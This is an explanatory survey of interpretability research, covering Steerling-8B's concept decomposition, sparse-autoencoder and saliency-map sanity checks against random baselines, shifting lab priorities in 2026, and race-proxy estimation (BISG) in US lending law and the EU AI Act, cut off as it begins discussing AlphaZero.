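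The largest gap in the explanation is everything the model computes before h. The table shows that "consumer lending" had an activation of 0.9 but not why. If a bank used such a model to write decisions, a concept like "credit risk" might be active because of the applicant's missed payments or because of their postcode, and the sum would be the same either way. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and promise only "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", not an understanding of the whole network.

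Integrated gradients, an existing method, offers a way to look further back. It changes a prompt word gradually from a blank into the actual word and adds up the effects on the output score. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) applies the same method to a concept's activation, which would be the way to check whether the postcode had raised "credit risk". The results are estimates. Training uses only whole words or blanks, never anything halfway between, although Madsen and colleagues say that the model has trained on the states along this path.

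(The link to training data is looser still. The system retrieves training passages that resemble the output, and the developers don't claim that those passages caused it.)

### Named, discovered and left over

To measure coverage, the team compares the sizes of the three contributions to a token's score:

share through concepts = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

In the loan example, the share for "loan" is (3.8 + 1.2) / 5.6, or 89 percent. The real model averaged 85 percent after its main training, 88 percent after the next stage and 89 percent after learning to follow instructions.

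These figures combine named and discovered concepts, and Madsen and colleagues don't report the two separately. In the example, the named concepts account for 68 percent and the discovered one for 21 percent. If those numbers were swapped, the total would be the same but the explanation would be far less informative. One trial on a smaller model suggests that the discovered concepts matter a good deal. Giving them more capacity raised the combined share from about 80 to 90 percent without improving how well the named concepts matched their labels.

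The formula also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 5 points to a score, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 10/11, or 91 percent, even though they cancel out and leave only the residual's 1 point. Nobody outside Guide Labs can tell from an average how often this happens.

The discovered concepts start out as directions without names. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs names them by looking at the tokens they promote most. One promotes British spellings, another the word "you" in six languages, and another broken characters from faulty text encoding. A list written in advance would probably omit that last one, so finding such concepts is an advantage over a fixed vocabulary. The discovered concepts are less coherent on average, mostly scoring about 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure where the named concepts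 the model was trained with mostly score 0.35 to 0.45. A comparison with random directions in the same model is still missing.

Names derived this way describe what a concept makes the model write, but not what activates the concept. A concept that promotes British spellings could respond to a British author, a formal register or a mention of London. An auditor who wants to know whether the author's nationality affected the output would need to find out which of these the concept responds to.

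The engineers chose the number of discovered concepts, 101,196, by tripling the number of named concepts, so it is not a count of the patterns that exist. In a trial, using five times the number of named concepts brought no measurable gain. To save memory, they also built all the discovered directions from the same 256 basic directions, so together these concepts can capture only a limited part of h, and the residual has to hold the rest.

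Ismail and colleagues' earlier design had no residual. Madsen and colleagues added one after comparing the two versions in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the residual, the share through concepts was 100 percent by definition, but accuracy at choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage levelled off at about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent with the residual. Guessing would score 25 percent. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, still count designs with such side channels as interpretable by construction, but say these designs trade some fidelity for capability.

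This arrangement handles factors missing from the vocabulary better than a plain bottleneck does. If the list had no term for an applicant's neighbourhood, the neighbourhood's influence could show up in a discovered concept that someone later names, or as a larger residual. But it could also leak into "credit risk", and then neither the discovered concepts nor the residual would reveal it.

### The cost in capability

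Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard benchmarks, slightly better than two older open models of similar size, LLaMA2 7B (48.2 percent) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3 percent). Four other models did much better, scoring between 60.0 and 67.3 percent. Training each of these six models took between 2 and 16 times as much computing power. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks and the five models it was compared with averaged about 45 percent.

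These comparisons can't isolate the effect of interpretability on performance, because the models also differ in data and computing power. Guide Labs didn't train an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model to match. It did train smaller models with and without the concept module, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module lowers performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale.

That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The small concept models in these comparisons spanned only about a 30-fold range of computing power. The smallest were also at a disadvantage, because the concept module made up about 89 percent of a model with a core of 10 million parameters, compared with 4 percent of Steerling-8B. This disadvantage fades as the models grow, which makes concept models seem to improve unusually fast. Extended far enough, the fitted curves imply that concept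 models would overtake ordinary ones, which is hard to believe. Madsen and colleagues themselves attribute the steep curves to the small models' disadvantage.

The curves predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, fairly close to the actual 2.72, based on experiments that used less than a two-hundredth of the computing power. This shows that the performance of concept models is predictable at larger scale, but not how much better an ordinary model would have done.

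The team's more surprising claim is that larger models become easier to interpret. All four interpretability measures improved with computing power in the small models. At full size, two measures fell slightly short of the simplest forecast. The share through concepts was 88 percent instead of 92, and the match between concepts and their tokens was 3.77 instead of 3.87. Overlap between the named and discovered parts was lower than forecast but nearly doubled after instruction training.

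The fourth measure, the concept loss, is almost uninformative with this many concepts. Its value of 0.002 is tiny because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. The annotator's test results suggest about eight labels per chunk. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would score about 0.0022. Guide Labs' other measure of detection is much more convincing. When one chunk has a named concept and another lacks it, the model gives the first a higher activation 96.2 percent of the time.

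### Training on the labels

In *simulus shortform*, simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, raises a more basic objection. The post compares Steerling-8B's design to a sparse autoencoder trained to match labelled concepts. Simulus worries that optimising a model on the same signals people use to inspect it could make it look interpretable while the reported concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

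Guide Labs answers this objection by arguing that the concepts are native to the model, since each concept's contribution is a term in the sum that produces the score, and changing it has to change the score. Guide Labs also reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which would be surprising if the model relied mainly on the residual. Together these points answer the objection for the last step of the computation. The benchmark result is the stronger evidence, because the sum would be exact even if the concepts were useless.

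But the objection also applies to meaning, where the answer is weaker. Training rewards the model for activating "consumer lending" on chunks with that label. The model can earn that reward with an activation that also tracks something else, such as the type of website the text came from. Removing the residual wouldn't expose this. The score for how well concepts match their typical tokens is no longer independent evidence either, because a later stage of training rewarded the model for writing a concept's typical words when engineers activated it.

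That stage was necessary because the first version responded badly to steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the activations to make the model write about it. About a third of the rarer concepts never became active at any strength. A language model rated the steered text for the presence of the concept and for quality, each from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
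| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after it | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering brings out the concept more strongly than asking the model for it, but makes the writing worse. Unlike the edit in the loan example, steering adds the direction in several earlier layers. Its effect then passes through the rest of the network, so the exact sum can't predict the result.

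Suppressing a concept also has side effects. When the team subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", the model became more likely to write unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The concept had been making those words less likely, an effect its name doesn't suggest, so the team now subtracts only a concept's positive contributions.

### A test on medical emergencies

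In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) independently tested whether editing concepts can correct mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 short medical cases, and it recognised the hazard in 51 of the 144 that doctors had judged hazardous. For each case, they picked the 20 concepts most associated with the case's type of hazard and set them to various values.

Of the 132 hazardous cases that a doctor wrote for the study, the model missed 85 and caught 47. The best of the main settings, which strangely switched the hazard concepts off, corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

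The result for random concepts looks much like the chance variation from running the model again. A model that catches 36 percent of hazards and answers each case afresh would, on average, correct about 30 misses and get about 30 previously correct answers wrong. So the edits may have done little more than disturb the model.

This wasn't an ideal test of the vocabulary. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only 8 percent of them are. The model Guide Labs released in February was also a base model, with no training in following instructions. The result doesn't contradict the exact sum, because the sum covers one token at a time. A triage answer could be up to 300 tokens long, and changing one token also changes the activations that produce later tokens.

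## Concepts found by sparse autoencoders, tested against random baselines

Guide Labs fixed a quarter of Steerling-8B's concepts before training and named others afterwards. A sparse autoencoder's concepts are all named after it is trained. It is a second network that takes the activations of an already trained model and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Another language model usually names each feature based on what activates it.

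Sparse autoencoders could find a concept that nobody thought to list, whereas TCAV can only test concepts for which an analyst has collected examples. But a large dictionary of learned directions will contain some that look meaningful by chance. Researchers have therefore run sparse autoencoders on untrained networks to see how good the results look.

### Building the dictionary

The idea behind the method is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts than it has activations, by giving each concept its own direction and relying on only a few being present at once. The autoencoder tries to recover those directions from the activations h:

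z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each zⱼ is zero or positive. The directions dⱼ, the weights W and the constants b and c all come from training, which minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the error in reconstructing h. The second is a penalty that keeps most of the z values at zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 directions for the 2,304 activations at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. Between 80 and 320 directions were active at a time.

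Suppose there are only two activations, h = (1.2, 1.6), and three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0.1 and no constant c:

| Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2d₃ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.6d₂ | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1.60 |

Training favours 2d₃. If the three directions stand for "loans", "refusals" and "loan refusals", the penalty leads training to use the single concept "loan refusals", even if the model handles loans and refusals separately. Steerling-8B's directions did not determine the same kind of choice between one concept and two.

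### Naming a feature and scoring the name

The formula doesn't describe a feature in words. To name a feature, Korznikov and colleagues collect up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly and ask GPT-4o-mini, a language model, what the passages have in common. The answer might be "terms related to measurements and quantities".

Researchers test a feature's name on 100 passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini gets only the name and the passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. If it is right about 44 of the first 50 and 46 of the other 50, the name scores 0.90. Random guessing would score 0.50 on average.

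This tests semantic faithfulness but not causal faithfulness, and it is fairly lenient. Suppose a feature that responds only to loan refusals is named "finance". Every passage that activates it is about finance and few random passages are, so the name would score well even though it is much too broad.

### Image explanations that survived a scrambled network

Testing explanations on a network with randomized weights became prominent with saliency maps, the highlighted pictures that misled participants in the TCAV study. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the maps after each step.

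Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM still produced almost the same maps after everything the network had learned was removed. Plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the class score, changed as they should, and so did GradCAM's maps.

In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. These networks could only guess the labels of new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

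If a map stays the same when the network changes completely, its content must come from something else, such as the picture or the network's layout. That is strong evidence against the explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are randomized, it can't have explained how the scans relate to them. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces images much like some saliency maps. People found the maps plausible because the maps traced the object's outline.

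Integrated gradients, which Ismail and colleagues used to trace concepts back to words in a prompt, had mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in the map after the team scrambled several blocks of layers. But the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, almost immediately became unrelated to the original ones. Someone who glanced at the picture without reading the numbers might have missed this change.

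The outcome also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. This time Guided Backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. When a picture contains only one object, a faithful map presumably looks much like an outline of it, so the original test may have been too harsh on some methods. Passing is still weak evidence that a map is faithful, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

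### Good names for features of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They used the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions:

- the trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
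- the same, but with the trained word representations left in place
- the model as it was before training
- a control in which every word arrives as fresh random noise, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B named 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each name to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. On the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. The gap between the two versions was wider for the smaller models.

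A random network's features can score well on naming because the network still receives real text. It turns the word "papers" into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for "papers". One feature of an untrained Pythia model responded to exactly that word, and its name was correct. Ravichander and colleagues' tense probes had a similar advantage. A high naming score can therefore be accurate without being evidence that the model learned anything.

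Other names described their features poorly. In a fully randomised model, one feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with possessions or authority.

### Random directions in the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first checked whether autoencoders can find directions known to exist. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 directions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and number of active features.

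When some directions were much more common than others, as they are in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. When all directions were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 percent, so the task was possible. Another type found only 3 of the 3,200 directions but explained about 67 percent of the variation. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the true directions. Similarly, random concepts could reproduce a network's answers in Schmalwasser and colleagues' bottlenecks.

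For real activations the true directions are unknown, so the team compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions. One had random directions that training could not change. Another could change its directions, but only within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. The third had a random encoder, so training could adjust how strongly h had to match a feature's random pattern to activate it, but not the pattern itself. These are the results for one type of autoencoder with 160 active features:

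| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The second measure picks the feature that best tracks a concept, such as a person's profession, and predicts the concept from that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test swaps features to try to change one fact the model states, such as making it write that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other statements about Paris. Its score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often the other statements stay the same.

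The names also scored 0.88 for directions near their random starting values, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

That conclusion is right, but "random baselines match trained autoencoders" would overstate it. The headline comparisons use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline matches the trained version on all of them. The strongest one is also less random than it sounds. If r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, training can reach

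d = 0.8r + 0.6u

This has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u, whereas two random directions among 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So d can learn a lot about u, and the encoder, which determines what activates the feature, can learn anything. With a random encoder, only about 30 percent of features had names scoring above 0.7.

An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.50, because it never changes the target but also never disturbs anything else. The 0.55 for random directions is only slightly better than that. At a later layer of the same model, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that the test wasn't measuring anything useful there.

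### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. Likewise, someone who checks 73,728 features for a link with loan refusals, at the usual 5 percent threshold, should expect about 3,700 false matches.

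Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that this correction only deals with the easy cases. In the harder ones, a result is far better than guessing but no better than the same method achieves on a random network. They propose running the method on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

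With 20 copies, all of which score worse, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on trained models with probes on randomised copies of those models. In BERT, an older language model, a probe for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but at no layer could they distinguish its result from those of 100 randomised copies. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers. Probes for the location of places did better, and in the last layers of a small Pythia model they clearly beat those on its randomised copies. Méloux and colleagues didn't run the test on sparse autoencoders, and rely on Heap and colleagues' work for that case.

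Comparing the trained model with a fully randomised copy shows whether training made any difference. If the copy keeps the trained word representations and only the rest is randomised, the comparison shows whether the later layers added anything to those representations.

Méloux and colleagues think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well. For instance, more activations of the same kind wouldn't show whether the model uses one concept, "loan refusals", or two, "loans" and "refusals". They recommend reporting every explanation that fits, or running more targeted interventions to rule some out.

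### The same outputs by a different mechanism

A sparse autoencoder only describes activations. A transcoder is a related network that replaces part of the model by taking a layer's input and predicting its output. This lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another, but it also introduces a new kind of error, because a transcoder can predict the right output without computing it the way the layer does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that two programs can likewise produce the same sorted list by different methods.

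Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, illustrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

On varied data, a transcoder learns exactly this. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5 percent of the data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised p and produced the whole answer, and it adjusted the three ordinary features so that they stayed inactive for p. The original layer has no such feature. The transcoder learned it because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

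As an invented example, suppose the memorised feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. For p this gives 1, 1 and 1, which is correct. If x₁ changes to 0.5, the real layer gives 0.5, 1 and 1, but the transcoder gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, provided its ordinary features remain inactive. Someone relying on the transcoder would wrongly conclude that x₁ affects all three outputs. Like the income rule that ignored debts, the transcoder fails when the input changes, even though it matches the layer perfectly on the repeated input.

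Olah suggests making the transcoder match both the layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the layer's inputs. This removed the memorised feature in this example, though the ordinary features were still slightly wrong. Olah describes the work as very preliminary. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in real language models.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

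Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing real. Both criticise the measures, and some measures do separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation is spread over different words:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word t. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an H of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an H of 3. In trained models, H rose in later layers. In randomised ones it was generally lower and didn't rise. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different words and also had accurate names, which is what one would expect of an abstract concept. The spread alone proves little, because the control made of noise had a high H too.

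Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier comparisons that favoured trained models, one on a single-layer language model and one on models trained on chess games. In Korznikov and colleagues' own tests, the trained autoencoder explained significantly more variation than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better at predicting concepts from one feature in 21 of 30 comparisons, and at editing in 20 of 30.

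Noise in the tests is part of the problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests in SAEBench, the standard suite, which Chanin helped create. Chanin thinks two of them should be dropped, partly because their scores fell at some settings as autoencoders received more training. The naming score was fairly stable when Chanin repeated the test on the same autoencoder, so a difference of 0.016 between two runs would be meaningful.

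The test that predicts a concept from one feature can detect only differences of at least 0.035, which is more than the 0.03 between trained and random directions in the table above. A newer version, with 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect differences of 0.004. It would be much better for comparing trained autoencoders with random ones, although even this version had difficulty distinguishing autoencoders of similar design.

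Interventions offer more direct evidence. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small, an old language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". An autoencoder found features that responded strongly to particular names. Switching one off reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73, and the effect was on the name that feature responded to. The features therefore had some influence, but the model still got 98 percent of the sentences right with 15 of the features switched off.

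Features that were more specific to one name tended to have less effect on the output, with a correlation of −0.56. When Munigety changed the wording of the sentences, the features still responded to their names, but their effects on the output became much weaker. An analyst who picked the features with the clearest labels would therefore have picked some of the least influential. These results come from one task on a tiny model, but they are a good reason to test a feature's effect separately from its label.

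Munigety treats features as candidates until an intervention confirms them, which is probably the best defence of the method. Méloux and colleagues explicitly exempt exploratory work from their statistical requirements because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. If the bank found a feature that responds to postcodes, it could then test whether postcodes affect its decisions, and the test would be just as valid if the feature had turned up by luck.

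*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds this division of labour into a concept bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder supplies thousands of unnamed features. The system adds features to the bottleneck one at a time, choosing those that best account for the remaining disagreements between the bottleneck and an ordinary classifier. The few dozen chosen features are named last. An automated system can propose a name and test it by editing pictures, for example to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands. The person may also notice that a correctly named feature, such as one for the background, should not affect the answer.

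### Use in laboratories in late 2026

The large laboratories no longer treat a complete dictionary of a model's concepts as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Neel Nanda, a member of the team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In a later project on models that recognise when someone is testing them, subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked, while the attempt at near-complete understanding was useless.

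Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable parts, and now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring a model's activations for problems that don't appear in its written reasoning.

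Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders as one tool among several. The June issue of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them valuable and introduced a new variant. The May issue reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour, which could help researchers choose which features to test. But experts still have to interpret the features. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that such tools "don't speak for themselves", and it has developed a method that describes activations in full sentences instead.

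Others doubt that the second network is necessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the individual neurons of modern networks are mostly understandable as they are. He reports that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer of an improved image network are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the older network that had persuaded many researchers otherwise. Studying neurons directly would avoid the errors that an autoencoder adds. But because random networks also have neurons, the names given to neurons would need the same controls.

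## Factors missing from the vocabulary: race in lending and AlphaZero's chess ideas

A search through a model's features can reveal a factor that nobody thought to list. In other cases, people know which factor is missing but lack data on it. For example, US examiners have long asked whether lenders treat applicants of different races differently, but federal rules stop most lenders outside the mortgage market from recording anyone's race. With the chess program AlphaZero, by contrast, researchers can generate as many games as they like, but people may have no words for some of the ideas behind its moves.

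### Estimating race from a name and an address

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to ask about race or ethnicity except where mortgage disclosure rules require it (Banking Exchange, *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice*). *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that, as a result, credit card and car loan companies must show that they don't discriminate by race but can't require applicants to state their race. They can only invite applicants to volunteer it, on the understanding that the answer is for compliance checks and won't affect the decision.

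The usual substitute for the missing entry is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that an applicant belongs to each racial group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, set out its version in *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014). It combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with figures on where members of each group live:

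P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of this product over all races)

The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, a surname carries no information about where someone lives. That is only roughly true, since families with the same name often settle near each other.

Suppose 30 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 60 percent are white and 10 percent belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 60 of every million Black Americans, 4 of every million white Americans and 8 of every million other Americans.

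| Group | Share of surname | Residents per million | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.30 | 60 | 18.0 | 0.85 |
| White | 0.60 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| Other | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

Each probability is the product divided by the total, 21.2. If the applicant moves to a neighbourhood where the three figures are 5, 15 and 10 per million, the estimated probability of being Black falls to 1.5/11.5, or 0.13, even though the applicant's race hasn't changed. The estimate is therefore a poor basis for explaining one person's refusal, and is meant instead for averages over thousands of loans.

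The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record. BISG's probabilities correlated highly with the race applicants reported. Earlier research had found that combining surname and address was more accurate than using either alone. According to RATA Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026), adding up the probabilities overestimated the number of Hispanic applicants in the CFPB's test by 4 percent.

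These are good results, but the benchmark contains errors. Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Details Differences in HMDA Reporting on Race* describes a later CFPB paper in which the probabilities matched the race recorded by lenders better than the race applicants reported themselves. A loan officer who has to record an applicant's race presumably relies partly on the applicant's name, so some of that agreement may be between two guesses based on the same evidence. Regulators also needed the method for car loans, and people who apply for those may differ from mortgage applicants.

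The CFPB nevertheless relied on BISG in car loan cases, including one that ended in a $98 million fine. Lenders objected at once. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) reports that two critics tried and failed to reproduce the measure from the CFPB's published code.

### When estimated race misstates the gap

Several studies had found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps in lending. Chen and colleagues traced the exaggeration to examiners turning probabilities into labels, for example by counting everyone above a cut-off as Black, which ignores the uncertainty.

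In the simplest example, 100 people apply from a rich neighbourhood, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. Another 100 apply from a poor neighbourhood, 30 from group A and 70 from group B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B, a gap of 40 points. An examiner knows only the applicants' addresses and assigns each person to the more likely group. The examiner therefore labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B, and estimates a gap of 100 points.

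Chen and colleagues propose counting each applicant partly in both groups:

estimated approval rate for A = Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that applicant i belongs to group A, and yᵢ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. In the example, this gives the exact figures, 70 percent for A and, using the probabilities for B, 30 percent for B.

It isn't always right. The table adds another of their examples, a lender that approves group B slightly more often than group A at the same income. The last row shows an invented lender that approves 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B in both neighbourhoods.

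| Lender | True gap | Gap from labels | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides by income alone | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Favours B at the same income | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Favours A in both neighbourhoods | 30 | 12 | 5 |

Only the last of the three lenders directly disadvantages group B, and both methods miss most of that disadvantage because addresses can't reveal differences in how neighbours are treated. The last lender approves 71 percent of applicants from the rich neighbourhood and 59 percent from the poor one. A lender that approved people at those rates regardless of race would leave the same records, but its true gap would be only 5 points, so a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) concludes more generally that proxy information alone usually can't determine the size of a disparity.

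BISG should do better than this example because it also uses surnames, which help to tell neighbours apart. Chen and colleagues' test on real mortgage applications also used location alone, so it doesn't measure BISG's error. In that test, labels generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, and the weighted method tended to understate it. An examiner could report quite different gaps for the same loans by choosing another cut-off.

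Even a perfectly measured gap doesn't prove that a model uses race. The lender in the first row doesn't use race and still has a gap of 40 points. To test whether a network infers race from postcodes and uses it in decisions, an examiner would need a probe, an intervention and reliable race labels for at least a sample of applicants.

### Rules on race data in late 2026

US law long treated such a gap as potentially unlawful in itself. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed one group, whatever the lender intended. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces Regulation B's wording on disparate impact to 1977. In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule removing that wording, effective 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency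 had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement, and now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

Despite the rule, disparate impact still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have their own laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts the largest effects on credit cards, car loans and personal loans, for which lenders generally have no race data. Federal examiners of these loans have lost their main reason to use BISG, though lenders can still use it to check themselves against state law. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that the courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

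The new approach suits human lenders better than it suits neural networks. A manager who wants to exclude Black borrowers may say so in an email, but a network that has learned to penalise certain postcodes leaves no such evidence, and its developers may not have intended to discriminate.

The European Union's AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. A bank that buys its credit model from another company can now rely on this permission too.

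The processing must be "strictly necessary". The bank has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and record why. It must pseudonymise and secure the sensitive data, restrict access to it and keep it from other parties. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The bank can use this permission now, although the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems such as credit scoring don't start until 2 December 2027.

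The European Commission had proposed the lower standard of "necessary", and the Parliament and Council raised it, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi is still critical, and its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards.

This is close to what the Harvard group wanted in 2017, which was to let companies collect protected traits solely to check their systems. However, the new provision only gives permission, and it expressly creates no duty for organisations that merely use a system to look for bias. Read literally, its ban on access by other parties would also stop a bank from giving the data to an outside auditor, who might then have to send tests to the bank and trust the results.

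### Chess ideas without names

Researchers don't need permission to collect chess positions. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure then explores how the game might continue. The network learned entirely from games AlphaZero played against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from it.

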